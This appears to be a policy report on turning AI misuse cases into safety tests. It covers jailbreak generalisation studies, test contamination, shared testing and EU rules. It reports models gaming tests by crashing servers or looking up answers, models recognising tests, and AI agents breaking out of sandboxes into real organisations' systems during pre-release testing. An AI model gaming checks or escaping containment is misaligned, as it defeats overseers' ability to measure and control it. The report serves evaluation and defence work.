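Test results can be very misleading if the withheld cases differ only in wording from those used in training. *Escalate or Close* (2026) examines AI systems that sort possible attacks on websites. It split its known attacks by their text, so the same attack in two encodings could end up in both the training and test sets. The paper warns that this inflates the results, and its main comparison avoids the problem by withholding whole families of attack from training.

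Withholding one family may not be enough, either. A detector in the same work classified, with high confidence, 56% of the attacks in one withheld family as harmless, but only 3% of those in another. A developer that had withheld only the second family would have thought the detector generalised well.

Withheld tests also become less valid with repeated use. If the training team keeps changing the safeguard after seeing its score, it will gradually fit the safeguard to the withheld variants. The International Network addresses the same problem in capability tests, where testers adjust their prompts. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks to adjust prompts and 20–30% for the final result, plus a few extra tasks for early experiments. For safeguards, the test team could also record each use of the withheld variants and replace them after a fixed number of uses.

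### Experiments on whether fixes generalise

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well developers could block a new kind of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples. The researchers showed the defender one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy. The researchers trained a classifier on these attacks to screen requests to three AI models that are now old.

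One study tested defences on new attacks that used strategies the defender had already seen, and on variants it had not. For instance, a defender that had seen requests hidden in one simple code faced requests in Morse code. The best method cut the attacks' success rate by 99.6% on the familiar strategies and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. That left 0.4% and 6.4% of the original success rate, a 16-fold difference. The fix clearly generalised, but a developer that tested only the familiar strategies would have overestimated how well it worked.

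The withheld variants also helped the researchers choose between defences. Filters that searched for patterns in the text did very well on familiar strategies but lost much more of their advantage on the variants than the trained classifier did. Without the extra examples, attacks succeeded against the classifier about 12% of the time across both sets, compared with 1.3% when it had the full number.

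The researchers wrote the variants themselves, and real attackers who studied the defence might find better ones. The method also assumes that the developer can detect a successful jailbreak and respond before it does much damage. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough when a single reply could cause great harm, as with biological weapons.

Later work suggests that fixes carry over less well to new families of attack. In *DARWIN* (2026), an automated attacker kept generating new strategies while the guardrail was trained against them. More varied training helped considerably. As the pool of strategies grew from 50 to 200, the success rate of attacks from families withheld from training fell from 54% to 26%, compared with 49% when the pool stayed at 50.

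The Sangfor results show the same limit in a commercial product. Ming and colleagues tested every version of the guardrail on all six threats, including those it had not yet trained on. After five rounds of training on other threats, the guardrail's score on requests disguised as mathematics had risen only from 58 to 69. Training on that threat raised the score to 97.

Fixes carried over to other examples of the same threat. The researchers reproduced three published attacks that they had never used in training, one for each jailbreak method the guardrail had learned. The guardrail's scores on these attacks rose from 71–82 to 92–97. These results are better evidence than the tests built from customers' traffic, because the training and test examples in those tests may have come from the same attackers.

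Sangfor's system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It took 16 to 24 hours to handle each of the six threats that were studied. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a similar weakness in another guardrail. That guardrail needed only two updates to block some simple attacks, but it learned more slowly from requests in Zulu and often never became as good at blocking them. A developer should therefore include less common languages among its withheld variants.

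Some defences generalise so well that they hardly need examples of jailbreaks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes one that rejected 96.44% of attacks after training on plainly worded harmful requests, compared with 96.58% when its training also included two kinds of jailbreak. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that a detector caught 99.98% of attacks from withheld families, with no false alarms, but it had the narrow task of recognising attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. These results are compatible with the weaker ones above because the defences and attacks differ. A developer therefore has to measure generalisation for each safeguard.

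Withheld attacks must include different settings as well as different methods. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 36 versions of one jailbreak that teaches a model a secret code. The best version succeeded 17% of the time against one model and 81% against another, and no single version represented the whole family. A developer that tries one version and reports a low success rate may have chosen a weak one.

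A suite also needs plainly worded requests. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) found in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* that some specialised detectors recognised known jailbreak patterns but missed the same kinds of harmful request without a jailbreak. One of them, LLM Guard, would have looked quite good on a suite made up only of known jailbreaks, but it caught no plain requests in 9 of 11 categories of harm.

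### Tests that models have already seen

Models can learn a test's answers from public text during training, or look them up during the test. In a capability test, either makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In a safeguard test, either makes it look safer than it is, because a model that has learned to refuse the published requests may still answer new ones.

In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of CAISI, searched the centre's records of past tests for cheating. In at least 0.3% of the records for Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, the model succeeded by finding answers or walkthroughs online. Cheating was more common in an internal test of exploiting known software flaws, where the model succeeded in at least 4.8% of the records by crashing the server instead of exploiting the flaw. Keeping a test private would not prevent this second kind of cheating, because it exploits the scoring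 and doesn't require knowing the answers.

CAISI used an AI tool to find suspicious records. Hamin and Edelman also recommend closing loopholes in the tasks and stating clearly what the model may do. These measures can catch a model that looks up an answer, but they can't easily catch one that remembers it from training.

To detect memorised answers, a developer can write a twin for each public task, with the same difficulty but different details. The developer should first check with people or an older model that the twins are equally hard. Suppose a model then solves 80% of 50 public tasks and 50% of their twins. The typical chance error in the difference is about 9 points, so a 30-point gap is strong evidence that the difference is not due to chance alone.

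Keeping test data private is the other main countermeasure. Defense One (2026) reports that NIST has started a voluntary programme that tests models on data they have not seen before. The programme begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it provides no evidence about misuse yet, but misuse testers could copy its method. Outsiders who run private tests on a developer's servers risk revealing the questions.

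Withholding a case from the safeguard team doesn't guarantee that it was absent from the underlying model's training data. *Escalate or Close* points out that lists of common web attacks are public, and that none of the providers it tested fully documents what its models were trained on.

### Tests that every new model passes

A test loses most of its value for comparing models when they all do well on it. In the simple version of item response theory above, the information a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 98%. A hundred tasks that a model has a 98% chance of passing therefore give about as much information as eight tasks that it has a 50% chance of passing.

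Misuse tests can quickly become too easy for new models, as Google's original cyber challenges and UK AISI's Zero Energy network did. Testers can then commission harder tasks, as Google has, or compare cost and time. Success rates on Zero Energy no longer separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, but the cost per run still does, which matters to a criminal with a small budget.

An easy capability test can still show that a model has a dangerous skill, but if every model passes, the test can no longer be used to show that a model lacks one. A few safeguard tests that every model passes are worth keeping, because old jailbreaks take few resources to run and a later change to the model could accidentally make one work again.

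### Models that recognise a test

Models may recognise a test suite more easily as it grows. If the same team writes every new case with the same kind of invented company and style of instructions, a model has more clues that it is in a test. That would worsen the problem Bengio and colleagues reported of models distinguishing tests from real use.

The International Network advises testers to report when a model mentions that it is being tested. But the Network also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that there is no established way to measure this yet. It is therefore unknown how much this recognition distorts misuse tests.

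Testers should compare two versions of each task that require the same work, one obviously artificial and the other with the clutter of a real business. For the flat fraud, the realistic version might include spam, old invoices and a member of staff who misspells names. This is fairer than simply comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, because the model may mention testing more often on unrealistic tasks, which may also be easier or harder.

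If the model helps the fraudster in 20% of the artificial versions and 50% of the realistic ones, the artificial test seriously understates the risk. If the rates are the same, the tester has learned less, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Comparing the results with usage records from the misused model can help the tester judge whether it did.

### Adding, revising and retiring tests

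Before first running a new test, the developer should decide who owns it, which variants to withhold, what result triggers action and what would make the test obsolete. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend having a plan for retiring a test and a contact person from the start. The tester should then run the test on the model that was misused and at least one other existing model, to learn how hard it is compared with the common tasks.

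When testers find a mistake in a test, they should correct it, change the version number and state which earlier results are affected. If only the scoring was wrong, rescoring the stored records may be enough, but if the task itself was faulty, they need to run the corrected version.

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons to retire a test, and the table applies those reasons to misuse. They recommend retiring part of a test when its data is leaked or unbalanced, and usually retiring all of it when the task is obsolete or its assumptions no longer hold. If a test contains wrong answers, the choice between partial and full retirement depends on how many there are.

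| Problem | Example in a misuse suite | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Too easy | Every new model solves the break-in puzzles | Add harder ones and keep a few for comparison |
| Leaked | A walkthrough of a puzzle is online | Replace that puzzle |
| Unbalanced | 95% of accounts are honest, so a monitor that flags nobody scores 95% | Rebalance, or score fraudulent accounts separately |
| Wrong answers | Experts find errors in a virology quiz | Correct it, or retire it if errors are common |
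| Obsolete task | Free tools translate scam messages just as well | Retire the test |
| Outdated assumptions | The test has a person copying each command, but attackers now let agents work alone | Build a new test |
| Changed meanings | Criminals adopt new slang for a drug | Update the wording and labels |

Wrong answers are a problem in this field. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a review that found errors in 57% of the questions it analysed from the virology part of MMLU, a widely used general knowledge test. A developer that relied on those questions could overestimate or underestimate a model's knowledge of viruses.

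Developers should be more reluctant to retire misuse tests as obsolete than they are with ordinary benchmarks. A method of misuse may disappear from usage records because safeguards now block it, and criminals could return to it if a new model lacked those safeguards.

Companies also have a conflict of interest when deciding which tests to retire. San Joaquin and colleagues note that companies have little reason to retire tests on which their models do well. With misuse tests, a company may also be tempted to retire the ones that make its model look dangerous. It should publish its reason for each retirement and run the old test one last time, on the same models as the replacement. San Joaquin and colleagues also propose letting government agencies or industry groups retire a test, with an appeals process for the test's developers. An outside body could also object when a company retires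 a test too soon.

### When to retest released models

Running a new test on older models is usually much cheaper than building it, and San Joaquin and colleagues point out that testers can do it immediately. But a developer with many models and hundreds of tests can't repeat everything. It should run a new test on a released model in at least four situations:

- The test comes from misuse of that model. The developer needs the result to check the test and to judge any fix.
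- The test covers a severe harm that earlier tests missed, and people still use the model. The most capable and widely used models should come first.
- A new model does worryingly well, and the developer had judged an older one safe without testing that ability.
- The developer has changed the model's safeguards, tools or computing limits in a way that could affect the result.

A model with public weights belongs on this list even if its developer no longer supports it, because people can keep using it. The developer can still warn likely victims and avoid using the old release as evidence that a similar new one is safe.

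Retesting also produces more false alarms. Twenty new tests on five released models give 100 results. If the results are independent and the false-alarm rate is 5%, at least one false alarm is almost certain. The developer should confirm an alarm before permanently restricting a model, but it can tighten monitoring immediately because customers lose little if the alarm is false.

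## Sharing tests and comparing results across developers

A developer that has turned a misuse case into a test can share the test with other developers without revealing the case or anyone's conversations. Those developers can then find out whether their own models would give a criminal the same help. But a shared test can leak, and two developers that run the same test may get scores they can't compare.

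### What is safe to share

The test built from the holiday-flat fraud has five parts that its developer could share.

| Part | In the holiday-flat test | Main danger | Who can usually have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Measure how many conversations a model can keep consistent | Very little | Anyone |
| Software | The program that delivers the messages and records the replies | Little, unless it includes attack tools | Anyone |
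| Tasks | The 400 enquiries, plus the fraudulent version and any jailbreaks | Models may learn them in training, and jailbreaks help criminals | A few examples for the public, the rest for named testers |
| Scoring guide | The prices and dates that replies must match | It gives away the answers, which in a weapons test may be correct instructions | Whoever scores the test |
| Results | How many conversations each model managed | A ranking tells criminals which model to choose | Anyone, once the developer has fixed any serious weakness |

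Publishing the honest letting-agency version could spoil the test but wouldn't help criminals. Publishing a collection of jailbreaks could do both.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's AI safety institute, advises testers to withhold hazardous datasets, attack methods and some of their test questions. A developer can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so testers have to withhold a large share to reduce this risk substantially. They can publish how they wrote and checked hazardous questions instead of the questions themselves.

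The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the details of biological tests into three tiers. The public gets the research question, the general method, a harmless example and the main findings. Trusted researchers, government agencies and other developers can also see full threat scenarios and detailed methods. Private datasets and specific weaknesses go only to people who need them for a decision, such as the model's developer or national security officials. Testers can share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

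Experts disagree about whether to publish the details of elicitation, the methods testers use to get the most out of a model. The Forum would share them only with trusted experts, because criminals could use them too, but it acknowledges that many experts want them public. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a model scored low because it is weak or because the testers didn't try hard enough. The Forum suggests publishing the hours spent and the general approach, which would at least reveal a very weak effort.

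The Forum also reports an argument that developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability. This seems right, because outsiders need the details to check the claim, and if it is true, the details give criminals little to exploit.

### Public software

Software is the easiest part to share. Anyone can use UK AISI's Inspect, which sends tasks to a model, handles errors and records the results. Its parts are interchangeable, so a developer could send another company the holiday-flat tasks and scoring program, and that company could run them without rewriting the rest of the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends such software because it reduces programming mistakes and makes results easier to repeat.

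Government institutes have used Inspect and a similar program, Moonshot, in joint tests. The institutes' scores still differed because each chose its own prompts and limits. Inspect also comes with many public tests, which are convenient but the most likely to be in models' training data.

### One supplier for several developers

A specialist firm can keep its tasks secret and use them to test models from several companies. Irregular is the best-known supplier of cyber tests. Under its earlier name, Pattern Labs, it owned the 50 challenges that Google's researchers used. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that OpenAI has cited the firm's tests in system cards for models including o3 and GPT-5, and that Anthropic used its SOLVE framework to assess the cyber risks of Claude 4.

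In principle, such a firm could rank all its customers' models on the same tasks. But each developer decides what to publish, and the published scores may come from different tasks or different numbers of attempts.

In summer 2026, models under test broke into the systems of real organisations, exposing a further weakness. A cyber test gives a model hacking tools and a simulated target, and the model shouldn't be able to reach anything else. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that several of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests before release. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs.

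That partner was Irregular, and other developers also reported problems with the firm. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all named it in their statements. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached one, after what Meta called a configuration error by the firm. OpenAI said a "testing environment misconfiguration" by Irregular let its agents reach the public internet.

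It is less certain that Irregular was involved in OpenAI's best-known incident, in which agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web (2026) lists this breach among Irregular's failures, but also says the models broke out of a sandbox (a sealed environment), which is a different failure from leaving an environment connected by mistake. Without firmer evidence, it is safer not to blame Irregular for the breach.

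Developers that share a supplier are more likely to fail together, though not necessarily more often. Suppose a supplier has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake in a given year, and a mistake affects all its customers. If three developers use three independent suppliers, the chance that all three are affected in the same year is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If they share one supplier, the chance is 1 in 20. The expected number of affected developers is 0.15 per year in both cases.

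Faults in the tests themselves can spread in the same way. If a supplier's scoring program gives too little credit, every customer's model will look safer than it is. Comparing the scores won't reveal the mistake, because they will all be too low. A developer could guard against this by occasionally having a second supplier test the same model.

A simple precaution against accidental internet access is to have a program inside the test environment try to reach an outside address before each run. The run should start only if the attempt fails. The developer should do this check itself, since Anthropic's problem began with a misunderstanding between developer and supplier. Someone also has to monitor the run, because the check wouldn't stop a model that finds its own way out of a properly closed environment. One advantage of a shared supplier is that repairing a fault once can protect all its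 customers.

### Developers testing each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than Claude models or OpenAI's o3 did. These models are now old, so the exercise matters mainly as a precedent.

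A rival has no commercial reason to overlook a developer's problems, but it might exaggerate them. Each company also knows best how to get good results from its own models, so its comparison of them with a competitor's may be unfair even if both companies act in good faith. One remedy is for each developer to recommend settings for its own model while the other company does the scoring.

The exercise covered models that were already public, so it came too late to influence their release. Testing a rival's unreleased model would be more useful, but the developer would have to reveal to a competitor how strong the model is.

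The Frontier Model Forum's restricted datasets of dual-use prompts let members run shared tests on their own models. A question about how a toxin works, for example, could come from a student or a poisoner, so developers need to know whether their models refuse such questions too often or too rarely. The Forum has reported no scores from the datasets. It also plans to distribute other safety material that is too dangerous to publish, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

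The main weakness of the datasets is that their prompts could accidentally end up in training data, since every member trains its own models. Members could reduce this risk by giving the datasets only to their test teams, and the Forum could keep some prompts back for occasional checks.

### Private tests on private models

When outsiders test a company's private model, they usually have to send their questions to the company's servers, where its staff could read them. The company can promise not to store the questions, but the testers have to trust that promise. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect testers' secrets particularly poorly.

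*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the first test of a company's private model to be designed so that neither side sees the other's secrets. The test uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so the company that owns the computer shouldn't be able to read the contents. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the enclave's software, which lets outsiders check which program is running.

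The test works as follows:

1. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it, while the tester prepares the questions and scoring code.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service. That party can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
3. Both ask for the signed fingerprint and compare it with the software they expect.
4. They upload their secret material through encrypted connections.
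5. They review and approve each other's code. Either can hide sensitive parts, provided that software confirms the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
6. The enclave runs the test and gives the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

AVERI, a non-profit research institute, used this procedure to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions covered weapons, cyber attacks and other dangers. They came from the industry group MLCommons, which held them in a reserve that no model had ever processed. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the replies. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model with its own private questions. Trask and colleagues report that the method worked but give no scores for the model.

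This was an advance on a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and UK AISI tried the technique with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. Both trials used PySyft, software made by the non-profit OpenMined. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* notes that the earlier trial used only public material, so there were no secrets to protect.

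The Google test still required a lot of trust in Google. The testers couldn't check all of the model's code because some of it relied on Google's private functions, which would have been too much work to replace. Google also provided the cloud service, and its systems signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave protects a user best when the cloud provider has no stake in the test, but here the provider also owned the model. Trask and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would help with the second.

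The technique also has to work for much larger models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) said in January that it needed significant efficiency improvements before it would be practical for the most advanced ones. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5% and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. But their test used a single graphics processor, and the largest models need many, so the figure may not hold for them.

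As with classified tests, a developer that sees only the result may not know what to fix. The tester could reveal a few of the questions that exposed the problem and stop using them in the test. The tester also needs evidence that the model in the enclave is the one customers will get. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that significant changes to a model may be detectable from its replies alone, but that researchers don't yet understand the limits of these methods.

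In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect the technique to be particularly important for cyber security and government tests. For instance, it could let a government agency keep its test questions secret from the developer. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), CAISI began working with OpenMined on confidential testing methods in March 2026. NIST said the work would use PySyft and inform voluntary standards. NIST's example was measuring AI's effect on workers' productivity, so the project may not lead to misuse tests soon.

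### What joint government exercises found

Government institutes have run the same tests on the same models to find out why results differ. In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B. On school maths problems, Singapore's institute initially got a score of 89.9%, while the American institute got 96.4% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

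All three institutes had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They compared code and records and traced the discrepancy almost entirely to differences in how their programs extracted answers from the replies and how long they let the model reason. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The American and British institutes got different scores on a reading test because they prompted the model differently. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. With the British team's basic instructions, the model scored 73.3. The American result better reflects what the model can do, while the British one is probably closer to what an ordinary user would get.

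The American institute also tested the model's general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

The network's third exercise, in 2025, tested two models as agents that could use software tools. The tasks, given in nine languages, covered fraud and leaks of private information. An agent could respond safely by, for example, refusing a fraudulent request or ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the agents behaved safely in about 40% of English tasks, only slightly more often than in other languages overall. In some comparisons, they behaved safely less often in English.

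The kind of task may matter more than the language. The highest rate of safe behaviour in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, while an earlier exercise based on conversations found rates of up to about 99%. The exercises used different models and topics, so the gap can't all be attributed to testing agents. But a developer that tests its safeguards only in conversations shouldn't assume they will hold when the model works as an agent.

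The scoring was unreliable too. Two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. Such errors can easily distort a comparison between developers. Suppose two developers each test a model that behaves safely in 40% of runs. A developer whose judge wrongly passes a fifth of the unsafe runs will report a safe rate of 52%, while one whose judge wrongly passes two-fifths will report 64%.

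In the cyber part of the exercise, the agents ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and faults affected 24 (40%) of the 60 it failed. Without those faults, its score could have been between 40% and 64%. The upper figure is probably too high, because the agents could still have solved the tasks another way, but a developer that reported only the 40% could make the model look safer than it is.

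### Why identical tasks give different results

Even without faults, a score depends on how many attempts the model gets and how the tester combines them. Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of attempts at a task, and the tester makes five independent attempts. The tester could reasonably report any of three figures:

- The average success rate is 40%.
- The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.
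- The chance of succeeding in most of the five attempts is about 32%.

The second figure is the most relevant for a criminal who needs to break in only once, but it is badly misleading for one who needs a model to work reliably every day.

Readers can't always convert one kind of score into another. If a model succeeds in 10% of all attempts, it might have a 10% chance on every task. A tester who allows ten attempts per task and counts any success would then expect a score of about 65%. But the model might solve the same tenth of the tasks every time and never solve the others, and then the score would stay at 10%. Developers therefore need to share the results for each task as well as the average, although they can label the tasks with code numbers to keep their contents private.

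Tools and computing limits also affect results, and their effect depends on the model. In the network's exercise, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped either model. UK AISI's later tests, described earlier, found that stronger models gained from much larger limits. A limit that is high enough for an old model may therefore be too low for a new one. UK AISI suggests first trying several limits on a comparable model, then choosing one above the point where more tokens stop helping much.

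Some settings favour one model over another. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, made one of the models in the exercise less accurate but barely affected the other, so using the same temperature for both might not have been fair.

Two testers can also get different versions of what is supposedly the same model. The International Network's guidance warns that companies hosting a model may compress it or limit how much text it can handle, which changes its abilities. It recommends running a few tasks first and, if the scores differ greatly from published ones, investigating why.

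Finally, some differences in scores are due to chance. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

### What developers must report for a fair comparison

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard, developed in consultation with 23 experts, for reporting on chemical and biological question sets. It includes a checklist that developers can follow and outsiders can use to grade their reports. The standard assesses only the reporting, so a bad test can still get full marks if the developer describes it clearly.

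Much of the checklist also suits cyber tests, but tests of agents need some additions. The table combines the two.

| What to report | Why readers need it | In STREAM's checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model version and which safeguards were on | A refusal can look like a lack of ability | Yes |
| Prompts, tools and other elicitation | A weak effort can look like a weak model | Yes, as elicitation |
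| Attempts per task, how the tester combined them, and limits on time and tokens | More attempts or computing can raise the score | Partly |
| The number of tasks, an example and the version of the test | Scores from different sets of tasks aren't directly comparable | All except the version |
| The scoring method, any AI judge and how often it agreed with people | A lenient judge changes the score | Yes |
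| The typical score and the range due to chance | A small gap may mean nothing | Yes |
| How people or another comparison point did | A score alone doesn't show whether the model adds anything | Yes |
| Faults in the test environment and shortcuts the model took | Either can distort the score | No separate item |
| What result would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer set it in advance | Otherwise the developer can explain away a bad result | Yes |

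STREAM also asks how much time the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation. These answers wouldn't affect the score, but they would help readers judge whether the developer rushed the interpretation or ignored a warning.

Some of these details are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and including its statement in the public report. That statement can assure readers that somebody has checked the test. But if two developers use different bodies, nobody may have seen both sets of details, and the scores may still not be comparable. A comparison of the most dangerous abilities therefore works best if the same body sees both sets of details.

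Developers have often left out the information needed for such comparisons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard and found them weakest at giving examples of test material and describing the conditions of elicitation. The reports came out before STREAM, so these gaps aren't evidence that developers have ignored it.

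## What laws and company policies require

Neither the European Union's rules nor the laws of California and New York explicitly require a developer to write a new test when it discovers a new kind of misuse. The EU comes closest by requiring developers to reassess a model's risks after certain discoveries, but it lets them decide whether the reassessment needs different tests.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale dangers that come from those models' abilities. The Act is vague about how to do this, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice with a chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, but according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that a developer who follows it complies with the Act, which is a strong reason to sign it.

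### How the EU's Code links misuse to tests

Suppose a developer tests only how well a model breaks into a single server, and after the model's release, criminals connect it to hacking tools and use it to move through several hospitals' networks.

The developer should learn about the attacks through the post-release monitoring that Measure 3.5 requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, lists 11 example methods, including bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, and monitoring of public forums and known malware for patterns of use. The developer must consider these methods but needn't use any particular one.

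The same measure requires the developer to give an adequate number of outside testers free access to the released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as no riskier than an earlier safe one. The developer can't retaliate against testers who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. An outsider who built a test from the hospital attacks could therefore try it on the model that the criminals used.

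Under Measure 1.2, the developer then uses what it has learned from monitoring and serious incidents to decide whether to increase "the breadth and/or depth of assessment" or do a full assessment again. Measure 7.6 makes a full one compulsory if the developer has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for releasing the model "has been materially undermined". The examples include:

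- a material change in how people use the model
- serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one
- developments that undermine the validity of the tests

The hospital attacks would probably fit all three. But the developer only has to finish within "a reasonable amount of time", unless it is deliberately changing the model, in which case it must finish before releasing the change.

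Developers also have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and opportunities to act haven't changed. A developer might therefore skip the update for an unchanged model even if criminals had started to use it in a new way. The model would then be reassessed only if the developer accepted that its original justification had failed.

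In a full assessment, the developer must consider its monitoring results, serious incidents and near misses when it identifies risks, and then write threat scenarios for those risks. It must also consider this information from similar models, so the hospital attacks should influence the scenarios for the developer's next model.

The link from scenarios to tests is weaker. Tests must be "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk" and include some open-ended exploration. A developer could write a hospital scenario, decide that its existing break-in tests were appropriate, and leave them unchanged.

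Appendix 3, which covers test quality, makes that harder to defend. Testers must be at least as good at eliciting the model's capabilities as the attackers in the scenario, so if the hospital attackers gave the model good hacking tools, the testers must do the same. When testing safeguards, they must take into account how far people have already got around them, including through known jailbreaks. They must also ensure that results are a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test, which a developer would struggle to claim if its model had scored badly on every cyber test and then helped criminals move through a hospital network.

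These provisions come closest in the Code to requiring developers to update their tests. They clearly require a developer to improve the conditions of an existing test, but they are less clear about whether the developer must add a task for an ability that no test measured, such as moving between machines.

### Exemptions and limits

A developer can skip much of this work, including outside testing, if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't add materially to the risk, and the developer must not foresee any materially different scenario.

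The usual weakness of such comparisons is that the older model may have been misjudged. The Code partly addresses this by not allowing a model to serve as the reference if there are good grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. When a reference model loses that status, the developer has up to six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. That is a long time, because a newer model can replace the one under review within months.

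The Code also covers only systemic risks. Developers must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. The holiday-flat fraud described earlier would probably fall outside all four, so a developer could know all about the gang and still have no duty under the Code to test whether its next model would give the same help.

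Outside testers get more protection than they do in many voluntary arrangements. They get the 20 business days mentioned earlier, and they must not depend financially on the developer. A strict reading of that rule would exclude a firm that relies on the developer's fees. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, held a workshop on how to judge testers' qualifications and independence and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

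The Code does very little to make developers share tests. Its fifth recital, part of the introduction, recognises the advantages of "sharing model evaluations methods and/or infrastructure". But recitals only help readers interpret the Code's commitments, so a developer that never shares a test doesn't break a commitment by not sharing.

### Incident reports under the Code

Commitment 9 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. The deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

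| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Suppose the developer learns about the hospital attacks on 1 March, nobody has died, and the hospitals have recovered. The first report is due by 6 March. It must cover the dates, the victims, the chain of events and how the model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks. If it resolves the incident on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July.

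The final report would be the most useful one for building tests, because it must analyze the cause, including the attackers' inputs, the model's replies and any safeguards that failed. In this example, it could arrive five months after the discovery. The developer has the information much sooner, and the Code requires it to investigate incidents so that the findings can inform its risk assessment.

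Other developers and outside testers have no right to see the report. The AI Office could still pass on what it learned, because developers must consider relevant information from the Office when they identify risks. If it sent every signatory a short, anonymized summary of the hospital attacks, each would have to consider it. The Code doesn't oblige the Office to do this, and confidentiality rules would limit what it could include.

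### Who has signed, and what the Commission has enforced

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list. Companies that haven't signed still have to obey the AI Act, but they can choose other ways to show that they do.

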